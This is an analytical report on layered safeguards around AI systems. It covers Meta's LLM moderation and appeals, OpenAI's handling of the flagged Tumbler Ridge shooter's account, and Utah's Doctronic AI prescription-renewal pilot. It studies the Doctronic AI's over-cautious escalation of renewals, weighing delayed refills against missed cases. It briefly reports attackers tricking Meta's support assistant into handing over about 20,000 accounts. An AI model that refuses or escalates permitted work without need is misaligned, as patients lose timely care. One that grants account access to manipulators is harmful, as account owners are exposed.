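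Meta knows about this problem and calculates wrongful removals separately for each type of harm before adding them up. The 13% figure came without a breakdown by type of harm.

The effect can differ between languages in the same way. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in less common ones. If an LLM cut the 90 to 67 but doubled the 10 to 20, it would make 87 mistakes in total, 13% fewer, while people who post in the less common languages would face twice as many. So the employees who complained about errors outside English and the company that reported a better average could both be right.

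Automated mistakes can also be concentrated in a short period, because one faulty update can affect every post the system checks, while reviewers in different offices tend to make scattered mistakes. Meta reported that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period, but did not say whether an LLM was involved. A quarterly average smooths out such an episode, but if it happens in the week before an election, the people whose posts are removed lose the chance to be heard before the vote.

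### Appeals with fewer reviewers

A wrongful removal does less damage if Meta soon restores the post. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts and appeals restore 40, leaving 60 down. If the LLM wrongly removes 87 and appeals still restore 40%, about 52 stay down and users are better off. If appeals restore only 20%, about 70 stay down and users are worse off, even though the LLM made fewer mistakes. The gain disappears once the restored share drops below 31%.

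Meta hasn't published restoration rates from before and after the change, so the employees' accounts are the main evidence. One employee told the Guardian that reaching somebody able to help had become much harder, even for people who know someone at Meta, especially in highly nuanced cases. Meta replied that users can appeal decisions they think are wrong, but appeals could remain available even after the people who understood such cases have left.

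The remaining reviewers may also each have more work. If a team loses two-thirds of its people and LLMs handle half of its cases, each remaining reviewer has 50% more cases than before. These cases will also be harder on average, because the LLMs take the routine ones first. Reviewers would then make more mistakes per case even if they were just as competent as before, so it would be unfair to compare their error rate with the LLMs' error rate on easy cases.

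Some users may never appeal because they don't know their content was restricted. An insider told the Financial Times that the LLMs "shadow-ban" harmless content, which means making it less visible without telling the person who posted it. The journalist would notice if a video were removed, but might blame a small audience on bad luck.

Meta now also offers an AI support assistant that can explain why the company removed a post and show the options for appealing. It usually responds in under five seconds, which could help many people who previously waited for an answer or never got one. But it can also act on accounts, and Hutchinson reports that attackers tricked it into giving them access to about 20,000 of other people's Instagram accounts.

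The support and moderation systems may also make the same mistakes. Meta used Gemini for both before telling staff to switch to Muse Spark. If the same model removes the journalist's video and later advises on the appeal, it may misread the caption both times. Having a person decide the appeal reduces that risk, provided they watch the video before reading the model's explanation.

Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24. That is an increase from about 18 a month to about 110. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many more mistakes Meta is making. The group counts only the cases it learns about, so the count could also have grown because more people had heard of the group, and Meta may have had good reason to take down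 some of the accounts. The 2026 figure also covers more than two months before the March announcement.

### The case for using fewer reviewers

Before LLMs took over much of the reviewing, about one removal in ten was wrong and many violations stayed up. The 2023 document about neglected scam reports described this older system. If LLMs can answer reports that nobody was answering, user reporting will become a working safeguard, which it mostly wasn't before.

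Review also harms the people who do it. Meta has outsourced some of this work to the company Sama in Kenya, where poorly paid reviewers had to look at some of the most disturbing material on the internet. Meta wants LLMs to take over the repetitive review of graphic content, and the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation independently, also sees sparing reviewers this exposure as a benefit. But reviewers who lose their jobs also lose their income. Meta could instead have used LLMs to screen out the worst images and kept its reviewers for appeals and ambiguous posts, although that would have saved less money.

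Some evidence suggests that LLMs have reduced harmful content. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. Prevalence measures outcomes, which a test on labelled posts can't do. But Meta announced in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The reported fall may combine a real change on Facebook with a change in how Meta measures it. Meta could separate the two by having people label the same samples from both periods.

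### Who answers for a removal

The journalist can take little comfort in the average user now facing fewer mistakes. Civil-liberties advocates start from that person's position and want users to get a reason for a decision and a way to have it corrected. In 2020, a month into the pandemic, when many platforms were rapidly automating moderation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that such systems should be temporary, highly transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) return to that argument in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, the first part of a two-part EFF series published in July, though they concede in the title that automation won't be temporary.

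Even if Meta's LLM reviewers are accurate on average, the company still needs both transparency and appeals, because they serve different purposes. Published error rates would let outsiders check whether Swahili speakers lose more posts than English speakers, which no individual user can discover. An appeal can restore a journalist's video even if Meta never publishes those rates.

Human review wasn't very accountable either, since users seldom learned which contractor had removed a post or why. An LLM can give reasons for every decision, and the Oversight Board expects better explanations as one benefit. But a fluent explanation written after a removal may not describe the actual cause of the removal. Some Meta employees worry that opaque AI systems make it easier to obscure contentious decisions. Meta says that its rules are the same for everyone and that claims of political enforcement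 are baseless.

In March 2026, the Board's co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the potential benefits of Meta's approach but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that such errors can be disastrous in a crisis. They urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, which the averages of 13% and 10% don't show.

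On 1 October 2026, the Board announced a wider inquiry in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked the public how LLM moderation compares with the older mix of classifiers and people, when a case should go to a human reviewer, how appeals should work and how outsiders could audit such systems. The inquiry will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Board intends it to produce guidance for the whole industry but gave no date for its report.

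The guidance may not change much at Meta. By the end of 2025, the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations. It says it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it feasibly can, but it can still reject the ones it explores. The Board's access could still be valuable if it includes error rates by language and policy area, or the share of appeals that succeed. The Board has not said whether it has seen those figures or would be free to publish them.

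## OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge: a correct flag that did not reach the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. The victims were her mother and younger brother, five students and an educational assistant, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account because of violent content. An automated system had flagged the account and people at the company had reviewed it, but OpenAI did not tell the police.

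Whatnot, DoorDash, Reddit and Meta can stop much of the harm they look for because it happens on their own services. If DoorDash blocks an insult, the Dasher never reads it. If OpenAI bans someone who is planning a shooting, the ban only ends the conversation, so the last layer has to be somebody outside the company.

### From the flag to the ban

OpenAI gave its own version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral.

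The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

The families and witnesses suing OpenAI allege that a specialised safety team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders overruled the team. In September 2026, new plaintiffs added that the decision came from the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it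 but does not know it first-hand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

The evidence that leaders overruled the safety team is weaker than the number of lawsuits suggests. Jones and Jones, who covered the first suits for Reuters, note that the complaint cites the Wall Street Journal's article about the internal discussions, so the newspaper and the complaint may be a single source on this point. Kwon's denial addresses Lehane and motives, but not whether safety staff recommended a referral.

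The remedy depends on which account is right. If the reviewers applied the standard and found that the case fell short, OpenAI needed a different standard. If they found that the case met the standard and managers overruled them, OpenAI needed a rule about who makes the final decision, because rewording the standard would not have helped.

### Credible and imminent

The old threshold required a case to pass two tests. A user who describes shootings over several days may be a credible danger without planning anything for this week.

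The attack came eight months after the ban. There may well have been no imminent threat in June 2025, so OpenAI could have applied its standard correctly and still not told the police about someone who later killed people. In James Reason's terms, the standard was a latent condition, a weakness already present in the system before the harm occurred.

A test of imminence suits a chatbot company less well than it suits an emergency call, where the police have to decide whether to send a car now. The company may get only one chance to assess a person before banning the account. OpenAI could wait for clearer signs only if it could still see what the person was writing.

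### The second account

After the ban, the user opened another account. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attack, when the attacker's name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company then gave the account to the police. The plaintiffs allege that the user had continued the same conversations on the second account.

A record of an earlier ban is an operational flag that would have been valuable here. A reviewer may reasonably take a violent story from a new user for fiction, but would read the same story differently knowing that OpenAI had banned its writer for violent content two months earlier. The flag works only if the service can connect the two accounts, and loose matching would also link banned users to innocent people, such as a sister who shares the family computer.

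ChatGPT's own responses are another possible flag. In its court papers, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI offers these numbers as evidence that the model behaved well. The plaintiffs dispute that, and the magazine Mother Jones has published conversations in which ChatGPT reportedly gave harmful help.

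Even if the model refused correctly every time, each refusal dealt with only one message. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an account's history reveals more than a single request does, and counting refusals is a simple way to use that history. The published totals do not separate the two accounts. If several hundred refusals came from the second account, even a crude rule such as "send any account with 100 refusals to a reviewer" would have sent it for review.

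OpenAI also says that in autumn 2025 the user complained about the newer model, wrote that she would use another company's AI, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If so, OpenAI had much less to detect in the last months before the attack. Even a better detector at OpenAI could not have read what she wrote elsewhere, but the police would still have had a file on her if OpenAI had reported her in June.

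### Why a better detector would not have been enough

The table follows the case through the layers, using OpenAI's own account of what happened and what it promised to change.

| Layer | What happened | Change that OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Flagged the first account | Periodic reviews of the detection thresholds |
| Human review | Confirmed that the user had broken the rules | Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
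| Ban | Closed the first account | None needed for the first account |
| Referral standard | Kept the case from the police | More flexible criteria |
| Detection of returning users | Missed the second account until after the attack | Stronger detection that gives priority to the most dangerous users |
| Contact with Canadian police | Never came into use | Direct points of contact |

Engineers who tested only the first detector would count this case as a success. It was a harmful case, and the detector caught it.

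Suppose 100 users are planning attacks and reveal something about it in their chats. The detector has a recall of 90%, and the company refers a fifth of the people it detects. The police then hear about 18 of the 100:

0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

Raising the detector's recall to 99% would bring the number to about 20, while referring two-fifths of the users detected by the current detector would bring it to 36. The higher recall might make matters worse if it came from a lower detection threshold, because reviewers would have less time for each case.

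A detector with better recall could have flagged the second account, and people would then presumably have reviewed it. But without a link to the earlier ban, they would have judged it as a new user's account under the same referral standard, so the most likely result would have been a second ban.

O'Leary promised direct points of contact with the police at the request of Canadian ministers, which suggests that OpenAI had no settled arrangement before. This did not cause the failure in June, since OpenAI never tried to make a referral. But if managers had decided to report the account, someone would first have had to work out whom to call about a user in a small northern town.

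### What OpenAI changed

In the February letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI may now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Specialists in mental health and behaviour now help assess hard cases. O'Leary also promised to keep working with the Canadian government on the referral criteria and on transparency about referrals.

OpenAI described its full process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) on 28 April, the day before the first families sued. Its automated tools include small classifiers, reasoning models (LLMs that work through a problem before answering), blocklists, and software that matches files against known prohibited ones. Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. A small share of cases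 goes to a deeper investigation, where staff rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

So the word "imminent" is still in the standard. Under the flexible criteria, OpenAI needs less evidence, but reviewers still have to decide whether a person who has named no date is an imminent danger, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about that.

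O'Leary's most important statement is that, under the newer protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered that account today. The company therefore accepts that the information it already had would justify a referral, and that it did not make one because of the standard it used then. But O'Leary wrote this 16 days after the attack, when the outcome was known. The statement would be more informative if it included how many other accounts from June 2025 OpenAI would refer under the new protocol. Neither the letter nor the April policy gives a number of referrals.

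O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack, but the letter includes no date for the looser criteria. If they were in force by the winter, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and might have found this one. Rechecking closed cases after a change of standard is an obvious step, and it takes little work if staff limit it to the cases they once debated.

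### The case against a lower threshold

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of its hundreds of millions of users. So few users are attackers that even a careful referral process is wrong about most of the people it refers.

The following numbers are invented. A chatbot has 500 million users, and in one year 50 of them, or one in 10 million, plan an attack and reveal something about it in their chats. The company can choose among three standards. The police spend ten hours on each referral.

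| Standard | People referred | Planning an attack | Harmless | Police hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 20 | 480 | 5,000 |
| Looser | 5,000 | 35 | 4,965 | 50,000 |
| Very loose | 50,000 | 45 | 49,955 | 500,000 |

Under the very loose standard, the company wrongly refers only one harmless user in 10,000, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the people it refers are planning harm. Checking everyone it refers would occupy about 280 officers for a year.

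Each time the standard is loosened, the number of harmless people reported for each additional attacker found also rises. Moving from the strict standard to the looser one finds 15 more people who are planning attacks, with about 300 harmless people reported for each. The next step finds only ten more, with about 4,500 harmless people reported for each. Officers who receive thousands of useless reports may also start to treat them all as routine, so some of the additional 25 might not be properly investigated.

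A false referral to the police can be much worse for a person than a wrongly deleted post. Suppose a novelist spends a week with ChatGPT on a chapter about a school shooting. The novelist can appeal if OpenAI bans the account by mistake, but if OpenAI tells the police, armed officers may arrive at the house, and a successful appeal later won't undo the visit. The danger is greater in countries where the police mistreat people.

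A lower threshold for reporting to the police can also harm people who are never reported. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting others may describe them to a chatbot before telling a doctor. If they believe the conversation could be reported, they may say nothing, and ChatGPT then has no chance to suggest help. The safety layers could also receive fewer warning signs.

Some of these drawbacks would be smaller if OpenAI had more options between a ban and a call to the police. DoorDash matches its response to the severity of a message, and OpenAI has begun to do something similar for distress. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice when reviewers find signs of acute distress, and in April the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These tools work only if someone has set them up in advance, and a relative is not always the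 right person to handle a threat of violence.

### The reply from victims and the province

British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026. Its lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Attorney General Niki Sharma stressed that the conversation was alarming enough to trigger an internal review. The families' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told NPR that people at OpenAI had made the decisions that destroyed so many lives.

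They have a good answer to the base-rate calculation, which starts from all users. OpenAI was deciding whether to report an account that an automated system had already picked out of hundreds of millions. Reviewers had confirmed the violation, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated what to do. The base rate of real danger among such cases must be far higher than one in 10 million.

Suppose employees have a debate like that about 200 accounts a year, and two of the users would go on to attack someone. Referring all 200 would mean 198 false referrals and 2,000 hours of police work, spread over many countries. Many people would accept that for a chance of preventing two attacks. The case for referral is much weaker if employees debate 20,000 accounts a year and there are still only two attackers. OpenAI, unlike the public, can know which number is closer to the truth.

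The police may also know things a chatbot company doesn't, such as whether there are weapons in the home, earlier police visits or complaints from a school. According to The Decoder, the attacker had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Neither company could see what happened on the other's platform, but an officer who received reports from both could have connected them. Because the police work from other evidence, they should be less likely to repeat the mistakes of OpenAI's reviewers than a second reader of the same chats would be.

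It is harder to establish whether one call to the police would have prevented the attack. That depends on what the RCMP already knew in June 2025, what the law allowed officers to do about violent writing, and whether any action would still have had an effect eight months later. The public evidence supports only the claim by the province's lawyers that a call "could" have prevented the attack, which is enough to show that OpenAI removed a chance to prevent it by not contacting the police.

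The lawsuits are also subject to hindsight bias. The public knows about the one banned user who became a killer, but not about the others OpenAI banned for similar writing who never hurt anyone. A fair test of the referral standard would need to include both kinds of user.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it", and argued that companies should be required to report violent threats. Such a law would settle who is responsible, but lawmakers would still have to set a threshold for reporting. If companies were penalized only for failing to report, they would have reason to refer almost everyone.

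### Other flags, other breaks

The families' law firm had already sued OpenAI in August 2025 over flags that led to no action. That case was for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had classified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the system gave some of them confidence scores above 90%.

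*Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, directed Adam to help or flagged the messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that the company used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

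If the allegations are right, the safeguards failed at different points in the two cases. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the flag reached people, who banned the account. In the Raine case, a detector kept producing scores, but those scores led to no action. A single flag for self-harm may come from a song lyric or a homework question, so letting it pass would be reasonable. Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, but a system that treats each message separately cannot use that evidence.

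According to Fortune, ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often did not. This is another reason not to measure protection by the number of flags. A service could double that number by making its classifier more sensitive, without helping anyone.

A third lawsuit concerns a human reviewer who allegedly overruled a correct flag. Edelson PC (2026), the firm behind all three cases, represents a woman whose former partner used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her. The firm alleges that OpenAI's system had flagged the man for "mass casualty weapons" and closed his account, and that a reviewer then restored it. The woman later sent OpenAI a detailed report naming him. Edelson PC says OpenAI promised "appropriate action" and never followed up.

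In that account, both the human review and the user report failed after the automated layer had worked. But the law firm chooses cases where something went wrong, so we can't use its lawsuits to estimate how often reviewers rightly restore a user's account after a false alarm.

### The courts and the privacy commissioner

Seven victims and families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California on 29 April 2026. Shortly before, Altman had published a letter to the town saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Another 30 people who were at the school sued in September, bringing the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributed the new suits to OpenAI's decision to withdraw from mediation, according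 to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues, among other things, that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are and where local police, schools and mental health services were involved. Sharma replied that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States.

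OpenAI's other argument is that a chatbot maker has no duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist, who may have to warn others when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Court papers with this argument became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers that case).

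This defence is consistent with the April policy, since a company can choose to call the police without a legal duty to do so. But if OpenAI wins, it will still set its own referral standard and could tighten the criteria again. If the plaintiffs win, every chatbot company will have a financial reason to refer more people, including many who are harmless.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted chats secret. Corley found that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The judge ordered the complaints and briefs to be released on 8 December and gave the two sides two weeks to propose how to handle the complete logs. Those logs could show what material the reviewers had in June 2025, but it would take internal messages and testimony to show why managers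 decided as they did.

British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner is also seeking documents in a separate investigation into the shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's order to produce certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner's office announced the challenge on 27 October.

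## Utah: AI prescription renewals with drug lists, doctors and staged review

Utah tests AI products by temporarily waiving some of its rules for companies that accept certain conditions. In its best-known test, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions written by a doctor or other licensed provider. Utah and Doctronic put their safeguards in a public contract, unlike OpenAI, which set its own standard for contacting the police and could change it at any time. The contract also sets out how doctors will move from checking every renewal in advance to checking a small sample afterwards.

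Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. Deseret News (2026) reported that the service launched in December, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

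### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A 70-year-old woman in rural Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner that helps prevent strokes, and has run out of refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps she goes through. Despite its title, it is the signed contract.

She first proves her identity through an outside service. She then photographs her pill bottle, and Doctronic's software checks the name on the label and reads the drug and dose. Next, the software looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, her case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

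The AI then confirms with her what she takes and why. It asks whether the drug is working, whether she has had side effects or new illnesses, and whether she has had the laboratory tests her condition calls for. It also asks about allergies and checks her other medicines and supplements for dangerous interactions. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI authorises one for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

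Suppose she has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone on apixaban. She bought it without a prescription, so it isn't in the pharmacy records, and the interaction check can catch the interaction only if she mentions the ibuprofen in the interview.

The AI has to escalate the case to a doctor if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is medically complicated or falls outside the guidelines. She can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor instead of filling it. A local pharmacist may have information that the AI lacks, such as that she was in hospital last month.

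Doctronic also uses an LLM to check every conversation for quality and safety. This check may add less protection than it seems to, because a second LLM judge counted as only about a third of a full layer in Yang's tests.

The last layer is reporting. Doctronic sends the state monthly figures on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal that it becomes aware of. If the woman goes to an emergency room with a serious bleed, the hospital may never contact Doctronic. Doctronic has to tell her how to complain to the state before the process starts, but she may not connect the bleed with the renewal.

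### A list that the AI cannot override

The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on a list attached to the contract (later accounts give 191 or about 190). The list overrides the AI, like the hard rules in Temporal's recipe, and this helps when patients try to trick the system. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. It added that hard stops keep the system from dispensing controlled substances.

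The list also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). The monitoring exclusion still allows some drugs for which laboratory tests are useful. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and kidney tests for people taking it are the memo's own example of useful laboratory results. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors usually adjust using blood tests.

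Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several other listed drugs. In response, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding fixed checks for some of the others. Before each renewal of apixaban, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and new use of aspirin or drugs like ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also need to see a doctor at about day 90, and a doctor would review the case twice a year after that.

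With that questionnaire, the system would no longer depend on the woman thinking to mention her ibuprofen. Whatnot and Reddit kept rules they had written before adding an LLM, while Utah proposed new rules because it didn't want to rely on the AI's judgement alone.

### The missing medical record

A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected. It doesn't include the kidney test her own doctor ordered last month, the hospital's discharge letter or a note that her doctor plans to stop the drug. Those are in her electronic health record, which Doctronic may not have.

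This gap can lead to a common-cause failure. If the woman's kidneys have worsened and she doesn't know it, neither the AI nor a doctor who reviews only what the AI collected will find anything wrong.

In its May memo, the office considered requiring access to the health record or a free video visit for renewal. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might be excluded. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer both options and record patients' reasons for declining.

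The office also pointed out that ordinary care often doesn't include a full review. In many practices, a covering doctor approves refill requests from a queue with little individual checking, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office conceded that these comparisons have limits, because Doctronic treats long-term illness, where a patient's history matters most.

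The office also argued, less convincingly, that requiring the health record would add only modest safety, partly because a doctor still reviews every renewal in the first phase. But that review is temporary, and it doesn't give the doctor any missing test results.

### From every case to a sample

The contract sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Cases covered | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
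| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. MedBound Times reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Drug Topics (2026) reports 250 requests. In the contract, the number refers to patients and isn't divided by class.

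The list has nine classes of drugs, so a count per class would mean 2,250 reviewed prescriptions and, more importantly, would guarantee 250 reviews for each of the riskier classes. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested all the drugs equally often, about seven of 250 requests would be for one of those five. With a single count across all classes, doctors could finish phase one after checking the AI on hundreds of prescriptions for drugs like allergy pills and blood pressure tablets, but very few for blood thinners.

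It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. The contract requires a doctor to review all 1,000 patients' cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written about seven months into the pilot, reports that the company plans to check 10%, or roughly 100. The office can amend the review plan in writing, so either the plan has changed or the article is mistaken.

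Late review is less of a problem here than on DoorDash, where a threat harms the courier as soon as they read it. A patient with a renewal usually keeps taking the same pill as the day before, so a doctor who spots a mistake that evening can often still phone in time to prevent harm. Monthly sampling protects individual patients much less. If doctors read 5% of renewals, 19 out of 20 mistaken ones will get no review unless a patient or pharmacist raises a concern.

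### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. They found 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

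The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one, so if the state kept to the contract, the results cover at most 250 patients, some of whom made several requests. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended renewal in about 180 of them, and chance alone could shift the 91% figure by about four percentage points either way. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company thought tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year.

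Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended renewal, at least one doctor considered it appropriate. A second doctor looked at the case when the first didn't approve the renewal and asked for more information.

For 100 requests, the results work out as follows.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 4 |
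| Renew | Neither doctor approved on the information available | 2 |
| Escalate | Doctor found the escalation appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Doctor found the escalation too cautious | 9 |

The 97% is a generous measure because only the cases that went against the AI got a second opinion. If a second doctor had also read the 66 approved renewals and wanted more information on 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations, although at least one doctor would still have approved 97%. Doctors disagree with each other, so some of the first doctors' objections were probably unnecessary, but some of their approvals may also have been mistaken, and the method had no way to correct those.

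The figures also allow a rough estimate of the AI's recall, the share of cases needing a doctor that it escalated. It escalated 19 such cases per 100 requests. If every objection by a first doctor counts as a miss, it missed between six and seven more, for a recall of about 75%. If only the two cases that neither doctor approved count, its recall was about 90%. Both estimates depend on the judgments of doctors who had only the information the AI had gathered.

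Most of these misses would reach the pharmacy unchecked in phase three, unlike in phase one. At 20,000 requests a year and the same rates, the AI would renew about 430 to 1,300 prescriptions for which a doctor would have wanted more information. Most of these patients would probably not be harmed, since a doctor may want a newer blood test even if the result would be fine.

### Over-cautious escalation

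The doctors judged that the system had sent them nine of every 100 requests unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of these requests. But in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

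Unnecessary escalation can harm patients. A patient who has to wait for a doctor may run out of tablets, and stopping apixaban suddenly can lead to a stroke. The office's memo cites an estimate that around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including running out of refills and not being able to afford the drug. Renewal software can fix only some of these difficulties.

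Tuning the AI to escalate less would probably also make it miss more cases that need a doctor. At the pilot's rates, 10,000 requests would lead to about 870 unnecessary escalations and 1,930 appropriate ones. If a change halved the unnecessary escalations but also lost 5% of the appropriate ones, about 430 patients would get their drugs sooner, but about 100 who needed a doctor wouldn't see one. Whether the change would be worthwhile depends on what was wrong with those 100, so Doctronic would need to test it on serious cases as well as measure average results.

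The state's caution seems right for now. On its status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits to patients yet and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 91% measures how often a doctor agreed with the AI. It would measure accuracy only if the doctor were always right and reached each decision independently. A doctor who starts from the AI's recommendation may show automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

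Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. The effect may be larger or smaller for approving refills, which is a different task, but the experiment shows that training and experience don't remove the bias.

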